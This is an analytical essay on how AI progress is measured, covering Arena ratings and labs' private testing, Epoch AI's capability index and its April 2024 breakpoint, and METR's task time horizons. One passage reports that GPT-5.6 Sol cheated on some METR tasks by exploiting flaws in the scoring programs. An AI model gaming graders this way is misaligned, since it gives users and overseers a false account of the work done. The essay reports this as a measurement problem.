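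The report says that, by the same measure, the gap between the US and China has "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best Chinese model was 39 points behind the best American one, which gives the American model about 56% of the votes between the two. The gap was 5 points a year earlier, so it has widened. Epoch AI's seven-month lag sounds like a much bigger difference. A plausible reason is that many questions people type into Arena are easy for every leading model, so the votes depend mostly on style. If so, the top models' ratings would be close even if their performance on hard problems increasingly differed.

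Convergence among the top labs is also compatible with any pace of progress. The gaps could have narrowed because the leader slowed down or because the others sped up, and we can't tell which from the size of the gaps.

### Launch-day tables

A company releasing a model chooses which benchmarks and rivals to show. Zvi found OpenAI's release graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra "somewhat selected", and some included only OpenAI's own models. But TecAdmin points out that Anthropic's own table for Fable 5.2 had Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on one benchmark, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

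The settings can differ as well. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at about 5% of the cost. Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable 5.2 at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had dropped nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used.

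The missing tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. If Fable averaged 50% on the other 113, for example, the missing nine could change its score by at most 3.7 points in either direction. The settings matter more for the claim about cost, since a model at its maximum setting can use a lot of extra computation for a small gain. They also affect the ranking. Zvi reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index only at its maximum setting, and tied with its rivals at 62 when set to xhigh.

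### Private testing on Arena

Arena's ratings come from independent voters, but labs found a way to influence the ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Arena's records and found that Arena let companies test several private versions of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Researchers at Cohere, a smaller competitor of the leading labs, co-wrote the study.

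Choosing the best-rated version helps even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-rated of 27 equally good versions will look about 20 points better than it is, almost as much as the gap between first and fourth place in March 2026. New votes after the release would gradually remove this luck, but not the advantage of a version that suits the tastes of Arena's voters without being more capable. The study also found that training on more data like Arena's improves results on tests derived from Arena, as Stanford HAI notes.

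Private testing can also make the lead change more often. On March 4, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top of Arena. The study's simulations show that such rapid changes can happen when companies test many versions in parallel and pick the best. On the ECI, both models scored below o1, which OpenAI had released the previous December, so neither took the lead.

Selection can put a lab ahead in a close race or produce a sudden jump, but it would be hard to keep ratings rising this way year after year, because the benefit grows very slowly with the number of versions. In the example above, going from one version to 27 adds 20 points, but adding another 10 points would take over 400 versions.

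A month after the two models shared the top spot, Meta released Llama 4. Critics accused the company of using specially tuned versions to climb the leaderboard and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. A year later, Stanford HAI still listed gaming among the main problems with AI benchmarks. Some testers have since made gaming harder. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis increased the share of its index that rests on private data and said the next version would go further. But labs can still choose which of their models to release.

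## Is the overall capability trend getting steeper?

To tell whether AI is improving faster than it did in 2023, researchers need a scale on which models from both periods get meaningful scores. A ranking of the latest models doesn't provide such a scale, and individual benchmarks rarely last long enough to do so.

### Why a single benchmark can't answer this

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the first and last of these scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the correction is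 unlikely to explain much of a 90-point rise.

Models also quickly approached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize. The best score rose from 3% to about 95% in roughly 16 months. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives 95% for Astra and 90% for Fable 5.1.

Neither test can show whether progress sped up in 2024, because models then scored close to zero. In Epoch AI's data, the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored 0% even on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. The sudden rise on Tier 4 in the first half of 2026 doesn't prove an acceleration either, because scores that follow a logistic curve rise steeply in the middle even when progress is steady.

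A benchmark would last longer if its questions ranged from easy to nearly impossible, but Zvi notes that this almost never happens. Designers tend to think their questions vary more in difficulty than they do, and they have repeatedly underestimated how much models would improve.

Replacing old tests with new ones causes a different problem, because the old and new scores aren't comparable. Within about a week in September 2026, Astra fell from 61 points to 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, and Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had dropped one saturated test and added new ones. A trend line joining the old scores to the new ones would wrongly suggest that the best models had suddenly become worse.

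### How the ECI puts models on one scale

The ECI deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows the same logistic curve as the chance of answering a single question:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

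where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Suppose models A and B take an easy test, models B and C take a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1.

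1. On the easy test, A scores 27% and B scores 73%. In log-odds these are −1 and +1, so B is two units more capable than A.
2. On the hard test, B scores 12% and C scores 50%. In log-odds these are −2 and 0, so C is two units more capable than B.
3. C is therefore four units more capable than A, although they never took the same test. B is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and two below the hard test's, so the hard test is three units harder.

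The result depends heavily on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put C only one unit above B. Estimating the slopes requires at least two models that have taken both tests. The capability gap between those models is the same on both tests, so any difference between their log-odds gaps must come from the slopes.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those would do little to connect the tests. They then used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores at once. The program didn't use the models' release dates or training compute, so the researchers didn't build in the steady rise that appears when they plot capability against time.

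### What a point on the index means

The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how big its units are. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

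The table shows what the points mean in terms of results on three mathematics tests: GSM8K (primary school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems for strong high school students) and the easier tiers of FrontierMath. It uses an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | | |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
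| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139 | | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | | 91% | 27% |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be linked through GPT-4, which has scores on the first and second tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has scores on the second and third. GPT-4 almost never solves a competition problem, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 13 points higher, solves more than half of them.

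These units also help answer the objection that AI capability has no natural scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's time horizon and found that a straight line explained 85% of the variation. Each additional ECI point therefore corresponds to roughly the same percentage increase in the length of task a model can complete. This makes a change in the ECI's slope more meaningful, although the index still isn't a true measure of intelligence.

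### What the index inherits from its benchmarks

The ECI can't be more reliable than the tests it combines. If broken questions keep every model below 85% on some benchmark, the missing 15 points count as a lack of ability, so progress looks slower than it was. Contaminated or lenient tests make it look faster. Many of the scores also come from outside sources, which used different harnesses.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. The method also weights each benchmark's average score equally, regardless of how many questions the benchmark contains. Splitting one test into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence without adding any information.

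A single capability score also hides differences between models. Claude models did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability would predict, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Still, the formula predicts most results fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The index doesn't measure speed or price. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The index can reflect Astra's higher score but not the time it saved.

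Epoch AI prioritizes testing frontier models, so its scores for small models are based on less evidence. This matters little for a trend in the best models. A bigger concern may be that Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. However, the code is public, and the main result doesn't favor any particular lab.

### The breakpoint in April 2024

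To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted a line whose slope could change once, at whatever date fitted best. That date was April 2024, when the slope rose 1.95-fold, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart in these units and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the two slopes correspond to roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data* reports similar figures from a later update, about 8 points a year before 2024 and 15.5 afterwards.

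The researchers had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the slope at least doubled, so a ratio of 1.95 fell just short. False positives are a bigger concern than this small shortfall, because a method that picks the best breakpoint will often find one in random noise. When the researchers ran theirs on simulated data without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average and up to 54% in the worst conditions.

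If someone initially thinks that a doubling is as likely as no change, and that the method never misses a real doubling, then detecting one should raise their confidence from 50% to only $1/(1+0.38)$, or about 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

Epoch AI also found a breakpoint in April 2024 in data up to December 2025, with progress 90% faster afterwards. This is weak confirmation because the analysis uses the same index and many of the same models.

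### Comparing eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's four-metric study from April 2026 used a tougher test. Its researchers compared how well curves fitted only to earlier models predicted the results of later ones. This is harder to pass because a flexible curve can fit past data almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

They tried eight curves: a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that keep getting steeper. Those five range from one that steepens barely noticeably to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

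For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were over the following six months. They repeated this each time they added the next model to the data. They also prepared the data in four ways, in case frequent releases were distorting the result, and checked whether removing a few observations would change which curve predicted best.

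The pair of separate lines did best on the ECI, on the logarithm of METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests, but several of the curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than of what happened next. Two straight lines would mean that progress changed speed once and has been steady since, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve would mean that it is still accelerating.

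The researchers also fitted the separate lines in hindsight, already knowing that reasoning models had arrived and mattered. The three measures overlap too, since the mathematics index and the ECI both include FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, in which models write code to classify unusual data. Guessing already earns some points there, and even perfect code can't reach 100% on some tasks. The researchers corrected for both with

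$$p_{\text{adjusted}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{raw}}-p_{\text{guess}}}{p_{\text{max}}-p_{\text{guess}}}\right)$$

For example, if guessing gives 50% and the highest achievable score is 90%, a raw score of 70% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. A single straight line predicted the adjusted scores best, so this measure showed no acceleration.

That result is hard to dismiss entirely, even though the period before reasoning models is short. Labs can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can check, and the three accelerating measures consist mostly of such tasks. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check. The ECI's doubling is better described as a doubling on the kinds of tasks benchmarks cover.

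### Why the bend comes before reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the breakpoint. That gap seems to count against the idea that they caused the acceleration, but it may be partly an artifact of the method.

Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits separate trend lines for non-reasoning models, which gain about 6 points a year, and reasoning models, which gain about 14. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. A single trend line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before that release to get from the lower line to the higher one. The two lines cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a breakpoint that spring is unsurprising even if nothing changed until September.

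The best non-reasoning models also improved, from 127.6 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is about 11 points a year, much faster than in the year before, so reasoning models probably don't explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the split isn't clean, because around the same time labs were also increasing inference compute and using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

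### How the start date changes the answer

A simple way to calculate the pace is to take two record holders and divide the difference in their scores by the time between them. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026, plus its score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later.

| Period | Scores | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 126.2 to 127.6 | 1.3 |
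| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 127.6 to 150 | 17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 to 167 | 16 |

The almost 13-fold speedup in 2024 calculated from these figures is not credible. GPT-4 was an unusually large step forward that no model beat for nearly a year, so a period starting at its release excludes that step but includes the whole pause that followed. The scores are also too uncertain for this comparison, because GPT-4's 90% interval (120.8 to 130.1) is many times wider than the 1.4-point gap between the two models.

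Epoch AI's estimate of a 90% acceleration uses data going back to late 2021, which includes the 7.2-point jump in a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The next table uses that older data and changes only the starting point, always ending at GPT-4 Turbo. The last column compares each resulting rate with the 17 points a year between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.

| Starting model | Score | Points per year to GPT-4 Turbo | Later pace compared with this |
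|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM (December 2021) | 109.0 | 7.9 | 2.2 times |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 1.4 | 13 times |

Progress sped up in every row, but the size of the speedup depends on the starting point. The first row is the most informative because it covers the longest period and is least affected by the timing of any single release. It is also closest to the estimates from lines fitted to all the record holders, which show progress becoming about twice as fast.

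The choice of breakpoint matters just as much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that, on Anthropic's version of the index, moving the breakpoint by one model, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, raises the estimated speed-up at Mythos from 1.86 to 4.28 times.

### How revised scores change the answer

Epoch AI's old scores change because it re-estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty whenever it adds results. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause these changes. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty while almost every model is failing it. Once some models do well, the estimates have to change.

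Changes in method also affect the scores. According to AIGazine, the index previously scored each of a model's settings separately but now uses the model's best result across all of them.

Most revisions are small, but they can matter when measuring growth over short periods. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported a score of 161 for Claude Fable 5, which implies a gain of about 13 points a year since GPT-5. By September, the score had been revised to 162.5, which implies about 15 points a year. GPT-5's score is fixed at 150 by definition, so the whole revision affects the growth rate.

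Mixing editions of the data also creates errors. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in the older edition, and GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6 in the newer one. Combining these scores gives a pace of 1.7 points a year, while either edition alone gives 1.3 or 1.4. An error of half a point changes the result by about a quarter over this shorter period, though it would be negligible over four years.

### Has there been a second acceleration since late 2025?

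Fable 5 held the record until early September 2026, when Astra raised it to 167. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted before Astra came out, predicted 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score was slightly above the prediction but well within the range that a steady trend would produce.

This rules out another doubling among public models. The trend line stood at about 152 at the start of October 2025. If the pace had doubled then, to 28 points a year, the best model would have scored about 178 by early September 2026, 11 points more than Astra did. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling within two or three months when all models sped up and the data were only moderately noisy, so a doubling in October should have been visible long before September.

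A smaller acceleration is possible. A line fitted to the seven reasoning models that set records up to October 2025 rises by about 13 points a year, while one fitted to the six that set records from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by about 17, with or without Astra. That would be an increase of about a third. The difference is roughly twice its standard error, but this ignores uncertainty in the scores and the choice of dividing date after the results were known. The breakpoint method often finds a doubling that isn't there, so a change of a third in 13 or 14 scores is only weak evidence of acceleration.

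The models released in November don't yet show whether the trend is getting steeper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1 about two months earlier. But without an estimate of that benchmark's slope, nobody can convert the gain into ECI points. Zvi observes that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable on the ECI, but this compares the two models with each other, not with the trend.

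The trend predicts a score of 168.0 for November 12, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 175 would be good evidence of a second acceleration, particularly if another lab matched it soon afterwards. A score of 170 would fit both a steady trend and a slightly steeper one, and telling them apart would take several more record-setting models.

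## Is the length of task that AI can finish growing faster?

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work, which is easier to picture than ten more points on the ECI. But it's easy to misread, and in 2026 the best models became too capable for the tasks METR used to measure it.

### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the method, which has four steps.

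1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score automatically. The original 170 included 66 small pieces of everyday software work, a varied set in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and some machine learning research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each.
2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks against the clock. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length.
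3. AI models attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often each model succeeds at each one.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is the same logistic one that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is $h_{80}=h\,e^{-1.39/\beta}$, because $\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx 1.39$.

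When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the whole curve ($\beta\approx0.58$):

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
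| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

A model with a five-hour horizon can still fail at tasks that take a person less than five hours. By this curve, the model failed at more than a third of two-hour tasks, but it would complete some that take a full day. The five hours refer to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model worked.

Whether a new model looks like progress also depends on the chosen success rate. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The choice matters less over longer periods, because 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons but have grown at a similar rate. Witkin acknowledges this even in *Against the METR graph*, a harsh critique of the method.

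The curve is least trustworthy at the ends. It implies that Opus 4.5 is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person seven seconds or less. But METR had already found in early 2025 that the models available then succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks that take a person under about four minutes. Testing a model directly is a better way to check for 99% reliability than reading it off the curve.

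### Seven months, four months or three

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released that November, had one of 320 minutes. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{320}{60}\approx 2.4$$

and the releases were 273 days apart, so each doubling took about 113 days.

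METR fits lines to data from many models to estimate how quickly the time horizon, the length of task that AI can finish, doubles. The original paper gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January, METR put it at about 196 days for the full series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

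These figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded horizons for five well-known models. The doubling times below are calculated from those horizons and the models' release dates.

| Period | Horizon at start and end | Days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 364 | 121 days |
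| GPT-4 to o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 632 | 190 days |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 245 | 113 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 182 | 91 days |

A trend line that starts in 2024 begins near the end of the slow period after GPT-4 and includes the arrival of reasoning models. A trend line that starts in 2019 includes the whole slow period, plus early years that must have been even slower, since doublings from GPT-3.5 onwards took only 136 days on average. Progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was almost as fast as recent progress, so the acceleration looks biggest when comparing 2025 with 2023 and 2024.

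The 89-day trend is also steeper than the progress made during 2025. If task length had grown at that rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, Opus 4.5 would have reached more than eight hours instead of five hours and 20 minutes. This suggests that much of the trend's steepness comes from 2024, although a calculation from only two models is too rough to prove it.

Changes in METR's methods add some uncertainty. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to their harness. A trend going back to 2019 therefore has to combine old and new measurements. Most of the 14 new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the effect is probably modest.

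METR then found a modelling error, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing, the doubling time would rise from 113 days to 130, still far below the trend's seven months.

The differences between these rates compound quickly. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they predict the following horizons for the best model:

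| Doubling time | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 hours | 18 hours |
| 113 days | 12 hours | 50 hours |
| 89 days | 15 hours | 91 hours |

METR estimated a time horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. That is twice what the seven-month trend predicts. But METR can no longer measure horizons that long accurately, so the estimate is not strong evidence for one of the faster trends.

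### How much depends on the human times

A model's time horizon can't be more accurate than the human completion times used to calculate it. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, though it may come from a few attempts or an educated guess. Witkin objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by adding the missing uncertainty to METR's analysis, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it averages the times, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in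 every version of the analysis.

If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. Witkin's objection about the sample therefore weakens a claim like "this model can do five-hour tasks" much more than a claim about the rate of growth.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. Suppose METR found especially strong people for its hardest tasks, so that tasks recorded as eight hours would take a typical expert 16, while the times recorded for one-minute tasks are right. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings, and going from one minute to 16 hours takes 9.9. The same progress would then include one more doubling, so the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for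 this bias without more data from METR and has asked for it.

This is one person's analysis, published under a pseudonym, and AI wrote nearly all of the code. But the code is public, and the main result is as expected from the mathematics.

### How the best models outgrew the test

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR had too few tasks that models usually failed. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could say little about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

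The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. Even at one doubling every 89 days, that is 11 months of progress. At the bottom of the interval, Opus 4.6 would be slightly behind GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. The estimate itself was twice that of GPT-5.2, as Lee points out, and this looked like a dramatic acceleration. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, one of METR's researchers.

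A small number of tasks produces this kind of noise even when nothing else is wrong. Suppose a set contains only five very long tasks, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. There is a 37.5% chance that it will solve zero, one, four or five of them, and so look much weaker or stronger than it is.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as "nearly saturated." Longer tasks would help, but *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate. If three experts each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to measure the length of that one task, and some of the experts may fail. If horizons double every four months, the longest tasks also have to become eight times longer every year.

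Cheating made the problem worse. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is over 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than a year of progress would. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

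There is more than one reasonable way to score cheating, because a single number can't measure both what a model would finish for a customer and what it is able to do. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what a customer would get. But it can make the model look less capable than it is, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

### METR's update of November 2026

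On November 20, two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic, METR published new results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Researchers added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. They found that the length of task AI can finish doubled about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is almost twice as fast as the trend since 2019, but nearly the same as the 113-day doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 in 2025, so it gives no sign that the doubling time was still getting shorter in 2026. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the 113-day figure rests on two models.

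The new tasks solve one problem but create another, because METR estimated how long they would take people, and the error in those estimates could vary with task length. Suppose the best model's horizon seems to rise from 5 hours to 100, but tasks estimated at 100 hours really take only 50. The horizon has then doubled 3.3 times rather than 4.3, and a doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.7. The slope isn't robust to this kind of error, which matters more as the share of untimed tasks grows.

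METR's update also uses a capability index, the MCI. Indices like the ECI have an advantage because researchers don't have to time a person for a week to find out how hard a task is.

Some of the other new tasks need judgment, and models did worse on these than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

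Models are improving at designing evaluations, however. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to contradict the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can pass the bar without being one METR would use. Either way, the ratings show improvement but can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

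The contrast matters because the original tasks left out much of what makes work difficult. METR lists several ways they differ from real jobs: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Lee adds that people at work often have to decide what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, said he wasn't surprised that models do worse on them.

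If these complications make real tasks harder by a constant factor, horizons on real work are shorter but double just as fast. If the factor grows as tasks get longer, METR's tasks overstate both the length of horizons and how fast they grow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues for the second view using companies' internal data. One example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in which agents completed 46% of OpenAI researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October. The next section discusses this dispute.

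### A second series, from cybersecurity

The UK's AISI similarly measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In December 2025, it reported that the length of task models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. That was much slower than METR's recent trend.

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the institute's earlier trend. But the two models appeared at almost the same time, so it's impossible to tell from their results whether the trend has become steeper. The cyber series also isn't fully independent of METR's, because both cover models from the same companies and METR's set includes cybersecurity tasks.

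The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. This is evidence that the fast growth in horizons isn't limited to success rates that few employers would accept.

### Could the curve be about to flatten?

These doubling times all assume exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, February 2026) argues that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well. An S-curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint (the inflection point), and then levels off.

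They fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models in METR's data that had been the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, already eight months in the past. METR had also considered an S-curve in its original paper but placed the inflection point far in the future.

An S-curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so if the single curve is right, horizons can never exceed twice their June 2025 level. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about three hours. If the curve passes near GPT-5, its maximum must be below about six hours. Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours by the time the preprint appeared, though the bottom of its wide interval was still under six. Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, and even the lowest of METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours. All of these estimates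 are noisy, but those for the three later models would all have to be far too high for the single curve to be right.

The failure may come from how Ge and colleagues fitted this curve. METR fitted its line by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10% gives an error of 18 minutes, or 324 when squared, while missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon completely gives a squared error of only 16. The last few models therefore determine the fit almost entirely, and they happened to lie close to a straight line, which is what the middle of an S-curve looks like.

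Their main proposal is more interesting. They split a model's horizon into a base ability, which comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and a reasoning ability that multiplies it:

$$h=\gamma_1\, b\,(1+\gamma_2\, r)$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are separate S-curves that depend on the release date, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are constants, and $r$ applies only to models trained to reason. On this view, base ability grew quickly and then began to level off, but gains from reasoning kept the total rising, so the total alone looks like one unbroken exponential.

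Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version that multiplies together several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all after that. The doubling time can only get longer, because each curve contributes less growth as it levels off. METR's doubling time got shorter in 2024, so the simplified version can't be right. The version with reasoning can reproduce the change because its second ability switches on partway through.

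They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on June 6, 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens.

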